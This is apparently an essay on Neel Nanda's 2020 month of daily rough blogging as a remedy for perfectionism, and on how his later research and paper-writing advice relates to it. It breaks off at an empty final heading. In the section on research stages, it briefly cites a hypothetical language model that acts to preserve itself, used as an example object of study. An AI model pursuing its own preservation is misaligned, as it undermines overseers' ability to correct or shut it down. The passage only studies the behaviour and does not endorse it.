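# Neel Nanda's month of daily blogging as a remedy for perfectionism in research

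## What Nanda did in the summer of 2020

Neel Nanda is an AI researcher who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. In June and early July 2020, before he began that work, Nanda set out to publish a rough blog post every day to become less of a perfectionist. He published 26 posts, totaling about 67,000 words. A week after finishing, he wrote a long retrospective in which he judged the month a success and urged others to try something similar.

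Perfectionism here means delaying, over-polishing or withholding work because its flaws feel intolerable, whether or not the work ends up polished. In *Mini Blog Post 21*, written during the month, Nanda called himself "a massive procrastinator, and a perfectionist". He said he usually put a task off, felt guilty about it, and then either missed the deadline or rushed the job at the last minute.

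Nanda finished a pure mathematics degree at Cambridge that year. *About Me*, the biography on his site, lists internships at the trading firms Jane Street and Jump Trading, then a year after graduation spent exploring AI safety as an intern at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI. He then worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, left to do independent research, and later moved to Google DeepMind. The podcast host Daniel Filan (2023), who had Nanda as an intern, gives the same sequence up to the independent research, and Robert Wiblin introduced him as head of the DeepMind team in an interview recorded in July 2025.

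### How the project began

The idea came from a productivity coach. In his retrospective, *Mini Blog Post 27*, Nanda recalled that when the two of them came up with solutions to a problem, he would resist committing to any that seemed imperfect. The coach suggested that he practise going ahead despite reluctance by making an ambitious commitment and keeping it, and Nanda was hesitant about that too.

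On the first day he gave a rather different reason. In *Mini Blog Post 1*, titled "The value of experiments", Nanda offered the project as an example of an experiment on oneself. He would write a mini post every day for two weeks to find out what being less of a perfectionist was like. The two aims overlap, since someone who rejects every flawed plan probably has trouble releasing a flawed draft as well, but a person could learn to keep a daily promise and still hate each day's result. In the biography on his site, Nanda mentions only the second aim, saying he started the blog "as an exercise in being less of a bloody perfectionist".

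That first post also explains why the project seemed low-risk to Nanda. He used "experiment" to mean deliberately changing something about his life, sticking to the change for a set period, and tracking what happened. He argued that experiments were worth running because a bad one does little harm, while the benefits of a good one last. Someone who tries ten new restaurants and hates nine has eaten nine bad meals, but can go back to the tenth a hundred times. He thought the argument was close to obvious, but admitted that he hardly ever ran experiments because doing so never felt urgent or like the default.

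Daily blogging fitted this definition fairly well. It had a plan and a set period, and Nanda timed himself and counted his words. But he did not specify a measure of perfectionism at the start, so the later verdict on it rests mostly on his own impression.

### The rule, the commitments and the drift

Nanda's central rule was to publish first drafts with hardly any editing. In the retrospective, he wrote that he thought of blogging as a separate activity with lower standards, and that he managed to hold to them. The one exception was introductions, on which he spent at least twice as long as on other passages. He reasoned that a reader who misreads the first paragraph may miss the point of the whole piece, and he called this "perfectionism done right". In his biography, he asks readers of the blog not to take the posts as a perfect statement of his beliefs, since he cut caveats that he would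 include in a proper treatment.

Nanda wrote about advice he often gave to friends. He wanted to be able to say in conversation that he had a blog post on the topic, and he cheerfully attributed this to smugness. These topics were also practical, because he had already explained most of the ideas aloud.

Nanda used several commitment devices, which are arrangements that make it harder to give up. He posted about the project on Facebook, bet with friends that he would succeed, and made promises to particular people. Nanda reported that these devices helped on the few days when he felt like skipping, but he gave most of the credit to excitement. He had begun with fixed writing times and found that they mattered less as the weeks went on, because he was thinking of ideas for posts in the shower, on walks and in bed.

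Nanda's plan grew from two weeks to a month, and from fifteen minutes a day to two to three hours by the end (he put it at more than three in the opening lines of the retrospective). The first post is about 700 words long, while the average for the month was about 2,600. Later posts tended to be longer, judging by the reading times listed for copies of four of them on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong: three minutes for the third post, four for the fifth, eight for the ninth and sixteen for the twenty-first. In *Mini Blog Post 19*, Nanda described spending the first half of a working day on his main project and the second half on a side project, "currently blogging, because this takes too damn long".

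Nanda had planned to write for fifteen minutes a day for two weeks, a total of three and a half hours. At his logged average of about 28 words a minute, the 67,000 words he wrote would have taken about 40 hours. He called the project a far bigger time sink than he had expected and still thought it worth the time. But the argument for trying quick experiments applied to his original plan, and the actual project took more than ten times as long.

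### The writing routine

In the retrospective, Nanda described his method for writing a post. He set a timer for five minutes, listed possible topics and picked his favourite. He then committed to that topic, set the timer for ten minutes and wrote a rough outline. Finally, he wrote the post from the outline, changing the outline as little as possible.

Nanda planned before he wrote because he regarded planning and doing as different mental modes, and thought that people lose focus when they switch between them. This order would suit a perfectionist, who has to stop reconsidering the topic and structure once the ten minutes of planning are up and can then only write.

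He didn't follow the timers strictly and valued them mainly for getting him started. He usually had a topic in mind before he sat down, and he stopped outlining early if ten minutes felt too long. Ambitious posts took longer, and he estimated that he could turn a vague idea into a clear structure with examples in 30 to 60 minutes, then write it up in two to three hours. In the first weeks, he tended to work a post out in his head beforehand for fear of not having enough to write about. Later he began with ideas that were still fuzzy, and he named the posts on friendship, self-image and emotions as the most notable results.

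The twenty-first post, "Taking the first step", illustrates the method well, although Nanda did not record how he drafted it, so its match to the routine has to be inferred from its structure. The post is about the gap between knowing what to do and starting to do it. In the introduction, Nanda set out the premise that willpower is limited and that starting an unpleasant task takes a burst of it, which he called activation energy. The post's plan follows from this premise. Under "Trying Harder", he covered the two obvious remedies, increasing the pressure to start (deadlines, promises to friends, money at stake) and lowering the barrier. Under "Zooming Out", he collected less obvious ones, such as taking a real break, writing down one's thoughts, or treating the task as an experiment so that failure at least yields information.

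The post still looks like a first draft, though at a sixteen-minute read it is no longer a mini post in any ordinary sense. Much of the text under these headings is nested bullet points, roughly like an outline that someone filled in but did not smooth into paragraphs. One careful rereading would probably have caught slips such as "monolothic" for "monolithic" and the filter of "this must good", which is missing "be".

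In the same post, Nanda describes applying short timers to other work. He was preparing a talk and had been putting off making a rough version, so he decided to try making the slides for each sub-chapter in ten minutes. That seemed too short and he felt a lot of resistance, but he did it as an experiment and found that it clarified the talk's structure.

### What came out of it, and when

Most of the 26 posts are about how to run one's own life. Two are on prioritisation, and others are on procrastination, motivation, friendship, taking the initiative socially, teaching and learning from conversations. A few are more abstract, on altruism or on what it means to optimise something. None of the titles is about neural networks, and Nanda's first interpretability post on the blog came two years later. He was pleased to have written something as long as a standard book. He also valued how writing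 exposed details he had been skipping over, even in ideas he believed he understood.

Nanda posted daily only that summer. He kept numbering his general posts and reached 51 in May 2025, so just over half of them date from the first month and the rest are spread over nearly five years.

Nanda's month of daily blogging took place in June and early July 2020, not around 2022 as some accounts say. The dates on the blog's pages show when he last changed each one, so they are only the latest possible publication dates, but they fit a pace of exactly one post a day: the fourteenth post was up by 23 June, the eighteenth by 27 June, the twenty-first by 30 June, the twenty-third by 2 July and the twenty-sixth by 5 July. If he kept that pace from the beginning, the first post went up on 10 June, the two weeks he had originally planned ended on 23 June, and he continued for twelve more days, making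 26 days in total.

Two other pieces of evidence fit these dates. In the nineteenth post, which by this reckoning belongs to 28 June, Nanda wrote of the past three months of social distancing, and Britain had gone into lockdown on 23 March. The retrospective, written a week after the month of blogging ended, would fall in about the second week of July. The LessWrong copies of the four posts went up on 25 July 2020, within eleven minutes of one another, according to the times on GreaterWrong.

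### Nanda's advice to others

About half of the retrospective is instructions for a daily writing project, meaning a commitment to write something every day for a fixed period. Nanda recommended starting with one week rather than a month, then reviewing whether it had been worthwhile. Because the week is meant to test whether writing is a good use of one's time, even a disappointing week is useful.

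He thought by far the most likely way to fail was never to start, and most of his practical advice follows from that. He advised readers to take five minutes to make a complete plan, pick a time of day, and put it in the calendar for each of the next seven days. They could change the plan later, but it was important to have a default. He suggested Medium as a platform because it takes almost no setup. His own blog was not on Medium because, he explained, he had obsessed over the format, which delayed his start by a long time.

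People he talked to about this often raised two worries. Some felt they had nothing to write about, and he advised them to set a timer for five minutes and list whatever came to mind. Others feared they had nothing original to write. He told them that a familiar idea in a new framing can still be useful, and that writers are poor judges of their own originality. His example was his post on becoming a person who "Actually Does Things", which he had considered very derivative but which was among the best received. The LessWrong scores partly support him. GreaterWrong shows 55 points for that post and 16, 10 and 6 for the other three.

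Nanda had placed bets on himself, but he advised against pledging £1,000 through StickK, a website that enforces such promises, even though he thought it would work well. He wanted people to use commitment devices to sustain existing excitement, not to manufacture it. He had already written in "Taking the first step" that many people find financial penalties stressful and that he had never got them to work well himself.

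Nanda also did not insist on publishing. He found writing in public helpful and more fun, but had seen it make other people anxious to the point of paralysis, and he thought much of the benefit did not depend on an audience. He suggested that a private blog would do, or a series of documents shared with a few friends. A private writer may well learn to write regularly and think more clearly, but gets less practice at letting other people see imperfect work, which had been central to Nanda's own version, where strangers could see the flaws. Nanda also told readers that he had made the retrospective deliberately persuasive, because he believed regular writing would benefit far more people than would take it up unprompted. He said that anyone who found it did not suit them should look for some other project to be excited about.

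## Whether publishing rough drafts weakened the perfectionism

Nanda's case for rough drafts starts from his theory, in the retrospective *On blog posts*, that perfectionism comes from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. He can see the flaws in his work, and putting out something flawed feels awful. Fixing the flaws takes time he could have spent on other things, but those things don't exist yet, so he doesn't feel their loss and keeps editing.

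Perfectionists may mostly be misjudging what they stand to gain and lose, and Nanda came to think this was true of him. He had doubted the blogging project, but it went well, so he concluded that he held out for perfect solutions more from conservatism and loss aversion than because he was "genuinely protecting something precious".

Publishing every day changed how Nanda weighed the time he spent tweaking posts. By the end of the month, he knew that he could write a good post from scratch in two to three hours. Two hours of tweaking, which had felt minor, now meant losing a whole post, which felt significant. About three months later, in *On Option Paralysis*, he calculated that ten hours spent agonising over fine details meant four posts he would never write. He recommended the same approach for money, which he converts into dinners out or holidays.

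Publishing also let him compare readers' reactions with his own sense of what was wrong with a draft. He found that he had been "fixing" things readers didn't mind, and decided that their feedback was a better guide than his "neurotic intuitions". A writer who releases only polished work would struggle to discover this, because readers never see the unpolished version and the writer can credit their approval to the polishing.

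The calculation that ten hours of agonising displaced four posts holds only if Nanda would otherwise have spent those hours writing. During the month he probably would have, since he had promised another post for the next day. Someone who stops polishing without such a promise may spend the time scrolling instead.

### Upside risk

Nanda also argued for publishing quickly as a way of seeking upside risk. In *seek upside risk*, a post from the same autumn, he defined upside risk as a small chance of a massive win against a reasonable chance of a tiny loss. His example was meeting someone new, since the two people may become close friends for years and lose very little if they don't.

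Some of Nanda's posts were mediocre and some, in his view, excellent. He found out afterwards which ones he was happiest with and promoted those, while people forgot the rest. On a site where readers vote, the voters do much of this sorting. A writer there should therefore care more about the best post than the average one, and writing more posts gives more chances at a very good one.

Nanda drew some support from an idea in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward. Such a program has to choose between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others. Under one common rule, it estimates a range for how good each option might be and picks the option whose range reaches highest. Untried options have wide ranges, so the program tends to try them.

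A reader objected that maximising expected value can lead to terrible bets, citing the St Petersburg paradox, a coin-tossing gamble with infinite average winnings that no sensible person would pay much to play. The reader proposed maximising the expected logarithm of value instead, so that each further gain counts for less. Nanda agreed that following expected value literally could be a mistake. He replied that in practice he would act if his estimate was obviously and massively positive and think harder otherwise, and that the two formulas should agree in the obvious cases. He had also admitted in the post that he was overstating his case and that some risks are large and hidden.

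Nanda's reply seems good enough for a hobby blog, where a dull post wastes an evening. But it depends on people forgetting weak work, which they don't always do. Nanda also suggested in the retrospective that writers who produce a lot can later go back to the original pieces, polish them and ignore "the dross".

### The speed comparison

Nanda's one measurement was of his writing speed. Before the month he had written a single blog post, *The Skill of Noticing Emotions*, and by his own account he was a massive perfectionist about it. He asked about ten people for feedback (the published version thanks nine) and redrafted the post in response. It took him about 20 hours to write 5,000 words, or roughly 4 words a minute. During the month he averaged about 28 words a minute, and he concluded that he had become seven times faster just by not editing.

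Nanda spent roughly 40 hours writing during the month, or about 90 minutes a post. At his old pace of 4 words a minute, the same posts would have taken about 280 hours, or nearly eleven hours each. In 40 hours at that pace, he would have written two posts like the one on noticing emotions.

A gap this wide is probably real, which is unsurprising because skipping several rounds of revision saves time. But the gap is much weaker evidence about perfectionism, because anyone who follows a rule against editing will write more words per minute, whether or not the flaws still bother them.

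The comparison also includes only one slowly written post, which was unusual. It described a technique Nanda had learned at a workshop, with a numbered procedure, a theory of why each step should work, and an appendix of 17 examples from his own life. It was also his first post. He had written 26 more by the end of the month, so an average over all of them mixes the effect of not editing with the effect of practice.

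His choice of familiar topics also helped, since he had done much of the thinking before he started timing himself. In *Your Standards are Too High*, Nanda later put his usual pace at 20 to 30 words a minute, including planning. At 20 words a minute, the month's writing would take about 56 hours, and the speed-up would fall from seven times to five. That is still a big difference, but the figure varies considerably with what counts as writing.

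Nanda said that feedback on the rough posts was, if anything, more positive than on the polished one, and he took this as evidence that most of his editing had been wasted. He didn't explain how he compared the two. The praise came largely from people who chose to message him, and readers who find a post dull seldom write in. He also thought the rough posts had flaws he could plausibly have fixed with more time. A fairer test would be to write a dozen posts on similar topics, polish a random half, and ask strangers to rate them all without knowing which were polished. Nanda had no particular reason to do this for a blog, but without a similar test he could say only that he wrote much faster and that readers were still pleased, and he couldn't say much about how good the posts were.

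The arguments about opportunity cost and upside risk can hold even if polishing makes every post somewhat better. Nanda could still do better with 26 rough posts than with two polished ones, because he has many more chances to hit on an idea that readers care about. He would do worse if a decent post needed polishing to be worth passing on. His figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

### Learning by writing

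Nanda also claimed that writing during the month exposed gaps in his ideas. He found it "much harder to lie to myself when it's put into words", which is easy to believe. People can mistake a vague impression of a step in their reasoning for the step itself, and may discover that it is missing only when they try to write it down.

One of his examples concerned motivation. He often used guilt to motivate himself and tended to treat things he wanted to do as obligations, which made him unhappy and led him to put them off. Writing a post about motivation helped him understand what excited him, as did the project itself, which he had designed around things he enjoyed, such as visible progress and messages from readers.

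A writer doesn't have to publish rough drafts to learn in this way. Nanda would have found some of the same gaps in his understanding while writing a polished post, and nine readers of a draft would presumably have pointed out more. But he could write up 26 ideas in the time two polished posts would have taken. If most gaps turn up in the first draft, he learned more per hour by moving on to another topic than by revising. That seems plausible to me, but he didn't measure his understanding before and after the month.

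Nanda's choice of topics worked against weakening his perfectionism. In his post on option paralysis, he wrote that his most valuable posts by far were those that clarified his thoughts, but that he was reluctant to start a post unless he already had a clear view. Familiar topics were faster to write about but probably taught him less than others would have, though he reported that something new usually came out of them.

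### Whether the change lasted

Weaker perfectionism could mean that Nanda works faster, that he feels less like a perfectionist, or that he feels the same and acts anyway. He kept his speed, at least on the blog. About three months later, he reported writing 20 to 30 words a minute, which is close to his average during the month of daily blogging. He gave no comparable figures for other work.

A week after his last daily post, Nanda wrote in his retrospective that he was "definitely still a perfectionist". He had become more confident that his perfectionism was a bias rather than good judgement, but he found that lesson harder to apply outside blogging.

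In *Your Standards are Too High*, written around the start of October 2020, Nanda described much the same guilt. Part of him remained convinced that everything should be easy and fast, and that he was failing if it wasn't. He had just given a talk that took 20 to 40 hours to prepare, including background reading. He was very happy with it, and thought that a talk a week, roughly the rate that pace implies, would be satisfying. Yet he felt that it should have taken ten hours at most, even while writing a post about how silly that feeling was.

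His remedy was to check his standards against records. He tracked his time in 50-minute blocks, in a weekly review compared the hours each project took with his estimate, and used the past figures for the next estimate. He would also imagine betting $1,000 that he would finish a project on time, and found that this often gave him a better estimate. He suggested being satisfied with any day that beat about 60% of his days, which would still push him to improve, but by an amount he could plausibly manage.

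Nanda worried that lower standards would make him complacent. In response, he imagined a button that would remove all his guilt about a task, after which he would drop the task and feel fine about it. He would not want to press the button, so he must have reasons for doing the work besides guilt.

Blogging was Nanda's best example of why records help. Writing a post always felt slow, but when he checked the numbers afterwards, his pace was usually typical. The month had given him a figure to compare with the feeling, so he could distrust the feeling even though he still had it.

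The evidence is more mixed on whether the month helped Nanda act despite perfectionism, though he had this aim from early on. In the month's third post, *Become a person who Actually Does Things*, he described getting around "paralysing perfectionism" by asking which choice would bring him closer to the kind of person he wanted to be, rather than whether a choice was the right one. A small decision could then go wrong without much harm, because he was using it to practise acting.

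By October, Nanda was still getting stuck. He had put off exercise for months because he wanted to find the best kind and was confused about the science. His coach told him that the best kind was the one he would actually do. He picked Couch to 5K, a running plan for beginners, and scheduled it three mornings a week. He agreed to pay a friend £20 for each session he missed without a good reason, and a month later he was still running.

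Nanda had started running only about a month before he wrote this, so much of the delay must have fallen in the same summer as the daily posts. Publishing 26 rough drafts had not stopped him from hunting for the perfect exercise plan. He ended the search much as he had ended about a month of dithering over the blog's platform and style, by choosing an adequate option and committing to do it regularly. The blogging may have given him a method that worked once somebody pointed out the problem, while leaving the underlying perfectionism largely intact.

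Nanda did release rough work later. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he recalled sitting in a call booth until three in the morning, talking through a research paper for three hours into a laptop microphone with hardly any preparation. He put the recording on YouTube. He made more of these videos as conversations, because he would turn up if he had arranged to meet someone but was "way more likely to procrastinate" when working alone.

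In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Nanda still called himself a perfectionist: "I'm a perfectionist. I often don't want to do things." He then said that he "broke this" by challenging himself to write a post a day for a month. He seems to have meant that he broke the habit of not acting, rather than the perfectionism itself. He had also held several research jobs in the intervening five years, and the work, colleagues and deadlines could also have helped. What he wrote in October 2020 suggests that the habit weakened more slowly than "broke" implies, since he was still avoiding ambitious topics and had only just stopped researching exercise plans.

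## Whether the month helped Nanda's research

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that besides changing his habits, the month had helped him produce "a bunch of the public output that's helped build the field" of mechanistic interpretability. He connected this to what he calls luck surface area, a person's exposure to good opportunities that cannot be planned. He thinks people can increase it by getting involved in many things and by saying yes often enough that others keep bringing them ideas.

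His example was an unedited three-hour video of him reading through a research paper, apparently the late-night recording he had described to The Inside View. It got about 30,000 views and became one of the most popular videos on his channel.

The claim is easy to believe. In 2022 the field was small, and newcomers needed someone to explain it. A perfectionist who knew as much as Nanda might have spent a year on one definitive guide, or never released it, while Nanda could put out a dozen rough guides and videos without knowing which ones people would want. Newcomers who learned from them would know his name, and some might later work with him or bring him an opportunity.

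There is some outside evidence that people noticed and used this material. Filan introduced Nanda in early 2023 as someone producing resources to help build the field. One reader of Nanda's 2025 guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* commented that they had been studying the subject since watching one of his videos.

### The retelling and the dates

Wiblin made a much stronger claim in his summary of the episode, writing that the posts from the daily challenge "helped seed the field of mechanistic interpretability". Nanda had said that the challenge helped him produce the output, which could mean output that came later. Wiblin also briefly listed ways for readers to increase their luck surface area, beginning with writing publicly. Someone starting out could easily conclude that a month of blogging had launched a research field.

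The dates rule out the possibility that the month helped Nanda's research. The 2020 posts are about self-improvement, and perhaps the closest they came to AI was a distinction between inner and outer optimisers. In his retrospective, Nanda called this probably his favourite idea to have clarified. AI safety researchers use similar terms for a technical problem, but he added a note that his distinction had nothing to do with AI safety.

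Nanda stopped posting daily after the month. In *About Neel Nanda*, he says he blogs when he feels like it, sometimes in bursts with long breaks between them. One burst seems to have come around the start of October 2020, when he published posts 31 to 38 in about two weeks. By June 2022 he had reached post 49, having published 22 numbered posts in the two years after the retrospective, or roughly one a month.

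Nanda had joined Anthropic's interpretability team as roughly its fourth member and was doing research there in early 2022, months before he first posted about interpretability on his blog that August. That post was about grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts getting new ones right. The field had researchers and published papers before he blogged about it.

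The burst of posts that fits his claim came that autumn. The list of interpretability posts on Nanda's site has ten entries dated between 14 October and 27 December 2022, four of them from the last week of that period. They include a glossary, a guide to prerequisites, an annotated reading list and several videos about papers. The earliest entry is the three-hour reading, which he described as a stream-of-consciousness walkthrough. By early February 2023, when he was about to join DeepMind, the list had grown to 13 entries.

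The month may have given Nanda a habit of publishing that he used two years later to teach people about a new field. This is a weaker claim than Wiblin's, and it's close to what Nanda said. It also fits the order of events, since most of the guides came out shortly before DeepMind hired him. But by then he had left Anthropic and was working independently, and one of his aims was to build the field, so he had other reasons to publish a lot.

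The popular video also depended on Nanda's knowledge of the subject, as well as a willingness to skip editing. In it, Nanda read *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an analysis of the type of network behind modern language models. Filan lists this paper as part of Nanda's own research. Probably few people would have watched three unedited hours by someone who had never worked on the subject.

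### Luck and a small field

When Wiblin asked how he had accomplished so much by the age of 26, Nanda answered that it was "mostly luck". He had entered mechanistic interpretability when there was a lot of excitement about it but hardly anyone was working on it. He said that people who join a fast-growing field at that point can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with ability. He also said he enjoys supervising, which many researchers do only grudgingly. He thinks he can have far more impact by making ten or twenty other researchers better.

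Nanda doesn't mention any blog posts in his account of how he got into AI safety, though he describes several chance events. He had planned to do a master's degree, but the pandemic made that less attractive. He also had a job offer from Jane Street. A careers call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with safety researchers, and he chose a year of internships instead, though he didn't enjoy any of them very much. Then Chris Olah offered him a job at Anthropic. He later joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but the team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived, and he took over.

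The month could still have made Nanda more willing to accept such chances. He tried AI safety partly because he could stop if it turned out to be terrible, and he said he would have stepped down if he had led the DeepMind team badly. But he had already argued in his first daily post for trying things that are easy to stop, so the month can't have taught him the idea and at most gave him practice in acting on it.

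Talent presumably mattered too. A commenter on Wiblin's summary pointed out that Nanda has two gold medals and a bronze from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and thought this must help a lot. In the interview, Nanda described himself as "decent" at what he does.

Nanda probably benefited from both luck and publishing. When a field is tiny, one person's glossary can reach a large share of the people entering it. Wiblin estimates that hundreds of people now contribute to mechanistic interpretability, and a new glossary would have to compete with existing ones. Nanda's timing made his rough guides more valuable, but he benefited from it only because he released them. It is impossible to tell from a single career how much luck and publishing each contributed.

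### Where rough work fits in a research project

Nanda's later advice is better evidence of how far the no-editing rule applies to research. In the interview, he divided a research project into three stages, explore, understand and distil, which he had already described that April in *How I Think About My Research Process*.

His example was a language model that acts as though it wants to preserve itself. A researcher first explores possible explanations. Exploration has succeeded once they have a specific hypothesis, such as that the model is confused by its instructions. They then test the hypothesis to understand the behaviour, perhaps by rewording the part of the instructions that might be confusing. Once they are fairly convinced, they begin distillation, making the evidence more rigorous and explaining it clearly enough to persuade someone who has not spent months on the project.

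Rough work suits exploration well. Nanda said that this stage often takes more than half of an interpretability project, and that people who don't recognise it as a stage feel they are failing because they have no clear plan. He recommends running many quick experiments, checking every day or two whether you have learned anything from them, and considering different tools if you haven't. An untidy graph does no harm at this stage, because it only needs to suggest what to look at next.

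Testing a hypothesis demands more care. Researchers get attached to their explanations, so Nanda wants them to look for flaws and design experiments that could disprove those explanations. He thinks people often run too many experiments at this stage instead of looking for one that would settle the question. Working fast still helps, but a careless test can leave the researcher convinced of something false.

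### Writing papers

Nanda's advice on distillation is much further from his rule for the blog. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), he tells machine learning researchers to start with the abstract, expand it into a bullet-point outline, and then write the introduction, followed by a full draft. After each step, they should stop, reflect and get feedback.

He suggests dividing time about equally among the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He reasons that readers spend a similar total amount of time on each. If a thousand people read the abstract for a minute and twenty read the main text for fifty minutes, for instance, both get a thousand minutes. In the interview he also gave the title an equal share, a fifth of the total, but admitted that he had not worked out how to spend that long on a title. He does recommend making a shortlist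 and asking other people which they prefer.

Nanda had a similar reason for putting extra work into introductions in 2020, the one exception to his no-editing rule. He advises researchers to spend three quarters of a paper's writing time on the parts that people see first. He also says they needn't put much effort into polishing appendices, since few people read them.

Nanda now asks for comments much earlier, when there may be only an outline and changes are easy to make. This seems consistent with his decision in 2020 that most of his redrafting was wasted. Outside readers also help because researchers know their projects too well to notice what will confuse a newcomer. The month had already taught him to trust readers' reactions over his own.

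His approach to caveats, which he cut from his blog posts, has changed more. In the interview, he said that a paper's key limitation should ideally appear in the abstract, because many people read nothing else. He thinks it is bad if readers come away with too favourable an impression of the work. Experienced researchers also tend to think less of authors who exaggerate, and may later decide whether to hire them. He wasn't sure he always gets the balance right himself.

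The no-editing rule saved Nanda from polishing sentences, but it also meant less checking, which matters much more in research. In his advice on papers, he tells authors to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least three quarters of them, and to repeat the critical ones in a different way if possible. He gives an example from his own work. Before he and his collaborators had their key evidence, he predicted which algorithm a small network would learn, and he felt very confident when the evidence seemed to agree. Later research showed that the network was doing something else.

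A mistake like this wastes other people's time if they build on the result. Readers can forget a weak post about friendship, but a false research finding may get more attention than a true one if it is more exciting, and readers can't always tell that it is false. The argument about upside risk is much weaker when the author gets most of the benefit of a success and other people bear much of the harm from a failure.

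Some rough research is still worth publishing. In February 2023, Nanda wrote up a project from his time at Anthropic about a year earlier and told readers it was incomplete. The project concerned activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run to see whether the output changes. Doing this separately for every part of a large network is slow, so Nanda described a faster approximation, attribution patching, that estimates the effects of many replacements at once. He still considered the technique useful in his 2025 guide. If he had waited to finish the project, other researchers would have had to wait longer for it and might never have seen it.

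Explanations of existing work are also fairly safe to publish in rough form. Viewers of the three-hour video could check the paper if something Nanda said sounded wrong. Readers can check a new experimental claim only if the author gives enough detail for others to repeat the work, and providing that detail takes some of the effort that a first draft avoids.

Nanda still uses blog posts to reach other researchers quickly, but he has relaxed the rule against editing. He thanked four people for help and feedback on the April 2025 post about research, and jokingly named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as his co-author because he had given it a long voice memo and a large collection of his old posts. In the interview, he described asking language models for brutal criticism and getting feedback on one blog post under headings such as "Slight Smugness". In December 2025, his team announced a change of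 research direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a blog post with eight authors and an estimated reading time of 32 minutes.

### What Nanda tells beginners about publishing

In his 2025 guide for newcomers to the field, Nanda encourages starting research early, but not publishing everything. He recommends spending at most a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Writing these up is optional, because the purpose is to practise running experiments and interpreting the results. Beginners who follow this timetable could work for up to two months before public write-ups become a priority.

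After that, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping most projects at the end of each sprint, keeping only those that look promising. He wants beginners to publish good write-ups of the projects that went well. In the interview, he called a paper a "portable credential", because researchers who take the time to read good work care little about where the author did it. He thinks well-analysed negative results are also worth sharing, and prefers them to poorly supported positive ones.

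This keeps part of the method from his month of blogging. Beginners still make many quick attempts without knowing which will succeed, but they choose the best before publishing, whereas Nanda published everything. The change makes sense for job seekers, because a busy researcher may read only one piece of an applicant's work.

Beginners can also be perfectionists about choosing what to work on. In the comments on the guide, a recent graduate asked how long to spend comparing research areas before learning the basics of one. Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would probably teach them more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading would. He warned that people entering the field often obsess over finding the optimal thing to do and forget that they need to do something. The graduate recognised the problem, having repeatedly followed links to new advice and changed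 plans each time.

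## Whether daily publishing works for other people

Hardly anyone has publicly described taking up daily blogging because of Nanda. In his retrospective, he says he talked "a few friends" into similar projects, but he doesn't name them or report how the projects went. Many people have since tried a month of daily posts, and those who explain where they got the idea tend to credit something else.

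The clearest case of Nanda's influence is Ben Grossman, who took up the idea of experimenting on himself and tried daily writing as one of several experiments. His essay about it appeared on a science blog, alongside Slime Mold Time Mold's *Links for November 2026* (2026). Grossman had complained to a friend that his habits didn't match his values, and the friend remembered a post by Nanda about experimenting on your own life, presumably the first of the daily posts. They settled on one rule, to commit to a new behaviour for a full week.

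Grossman's first four experiments went fairly well. He slept much better with his phone out of the bedroom, and still kept it out two months later. He constantly failed to give up sarcasm, but learned when his sarcasm was unkind. The fifth experiment, writing every day, "flopped". He managed about 15 minutes on each of the first two days and by the fifth had barely opened the document. He found writing difficult and hadn't felt good about the experiment from the start. Afterwards he felt guilty and stopped experimenting for a couple of weeks.

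Grossman's week partly supports Nanda's view that even a disappointing trial is useful, because Grossman concluded from it that an experiment should aim at a behaviour rather than a finished product. But Nanda doesn't account for the guilt and the lost weeks, which were also drawbacks, though small ones.

### Inkhaven

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran a much larger trial in November 2025. Participants in Inkhaven, a residency at its Berkeley conference centre, had to publish at least 500 words a day for 30 days or leave. The organiser, Ben Pace, credited National Novel Writing Month as an inspiration in his announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, and did not mention Nanda.

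Pace had seen fellowships last for months or years and publish almost nothing. He also thought publishing regularly stops writers from deceiving themselves about how good their work would be if they released it. In *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described the aim as destroying procrastination and training people to write regularly. Nanda wanted something similar, but the conditions were very different. Most residents were paying to be there, and they had coaches, editors and dozens of other writers around them.

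All 41 residents finished, which makes 1,230 posts. *Every Lighthaven Writing Residency*, a humorous account, puts the total at 1.7 million words. If that figure is right, the average post was about 1,400 words, nearly three times the minimum and roughly half the length of Nanda's.

Pace surveyed the residents as the month was ending and published the results in *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven*. Thirty-six of the 41 replied, giving the format of 30 posts in 30 days an average rating of 6.4 and a median of 7. About as many had lowered their opinion of the format as had raised it, though Pace had rather expected everyone to call it great and much better than they had thought it would be. They rated the residency as a whole higher, only a little below several large conferences, which had averaged between 8.2 and 8.7.

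One resident called the month "Very stressful, very satisfying", and another found the first two weeks hard and the rest all right. Two who rated their stress 6 and 7 said they were happy with that amount. Pace was more worried about exhaustion than stress. Residents complained of brain fog and of evenings that went on until one in the morning, and he thought he would probably set an earlier deadline next time.

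When asked for the best thing about the month, 19 people named something related to writing and 16 named the other people. Several were pleased that they had finished old drafts or learned that they could write daily. One said the month had helped them confront their procrastination, but that they had published "a lot of garbage filler" on more than a couple of evenings. When asked for the worst thing, six people gave conflicting answers about ambition or longer pieces. One resident blamed the daily schedule for a run of middling posts and no big ones, while another said they had focused too much on the big ones. Elsewhere in the survey, a resident who had wanted to write carefully about sensitive subjects reported not publishing most of those posts.

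These answers are decent evidence that people who sign up for such a month can finish it and mostly don't regret it. They are much weaker evidence about perfectionism, which Pace did not measure. He also asked while the residents were still tired, proud and among friends, before they had gone home and could see whether the habit would last. Lightcone held a second residency in April 2026 and a third that November, so the format has at least kept attracting people.

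### AI researchers who tried it

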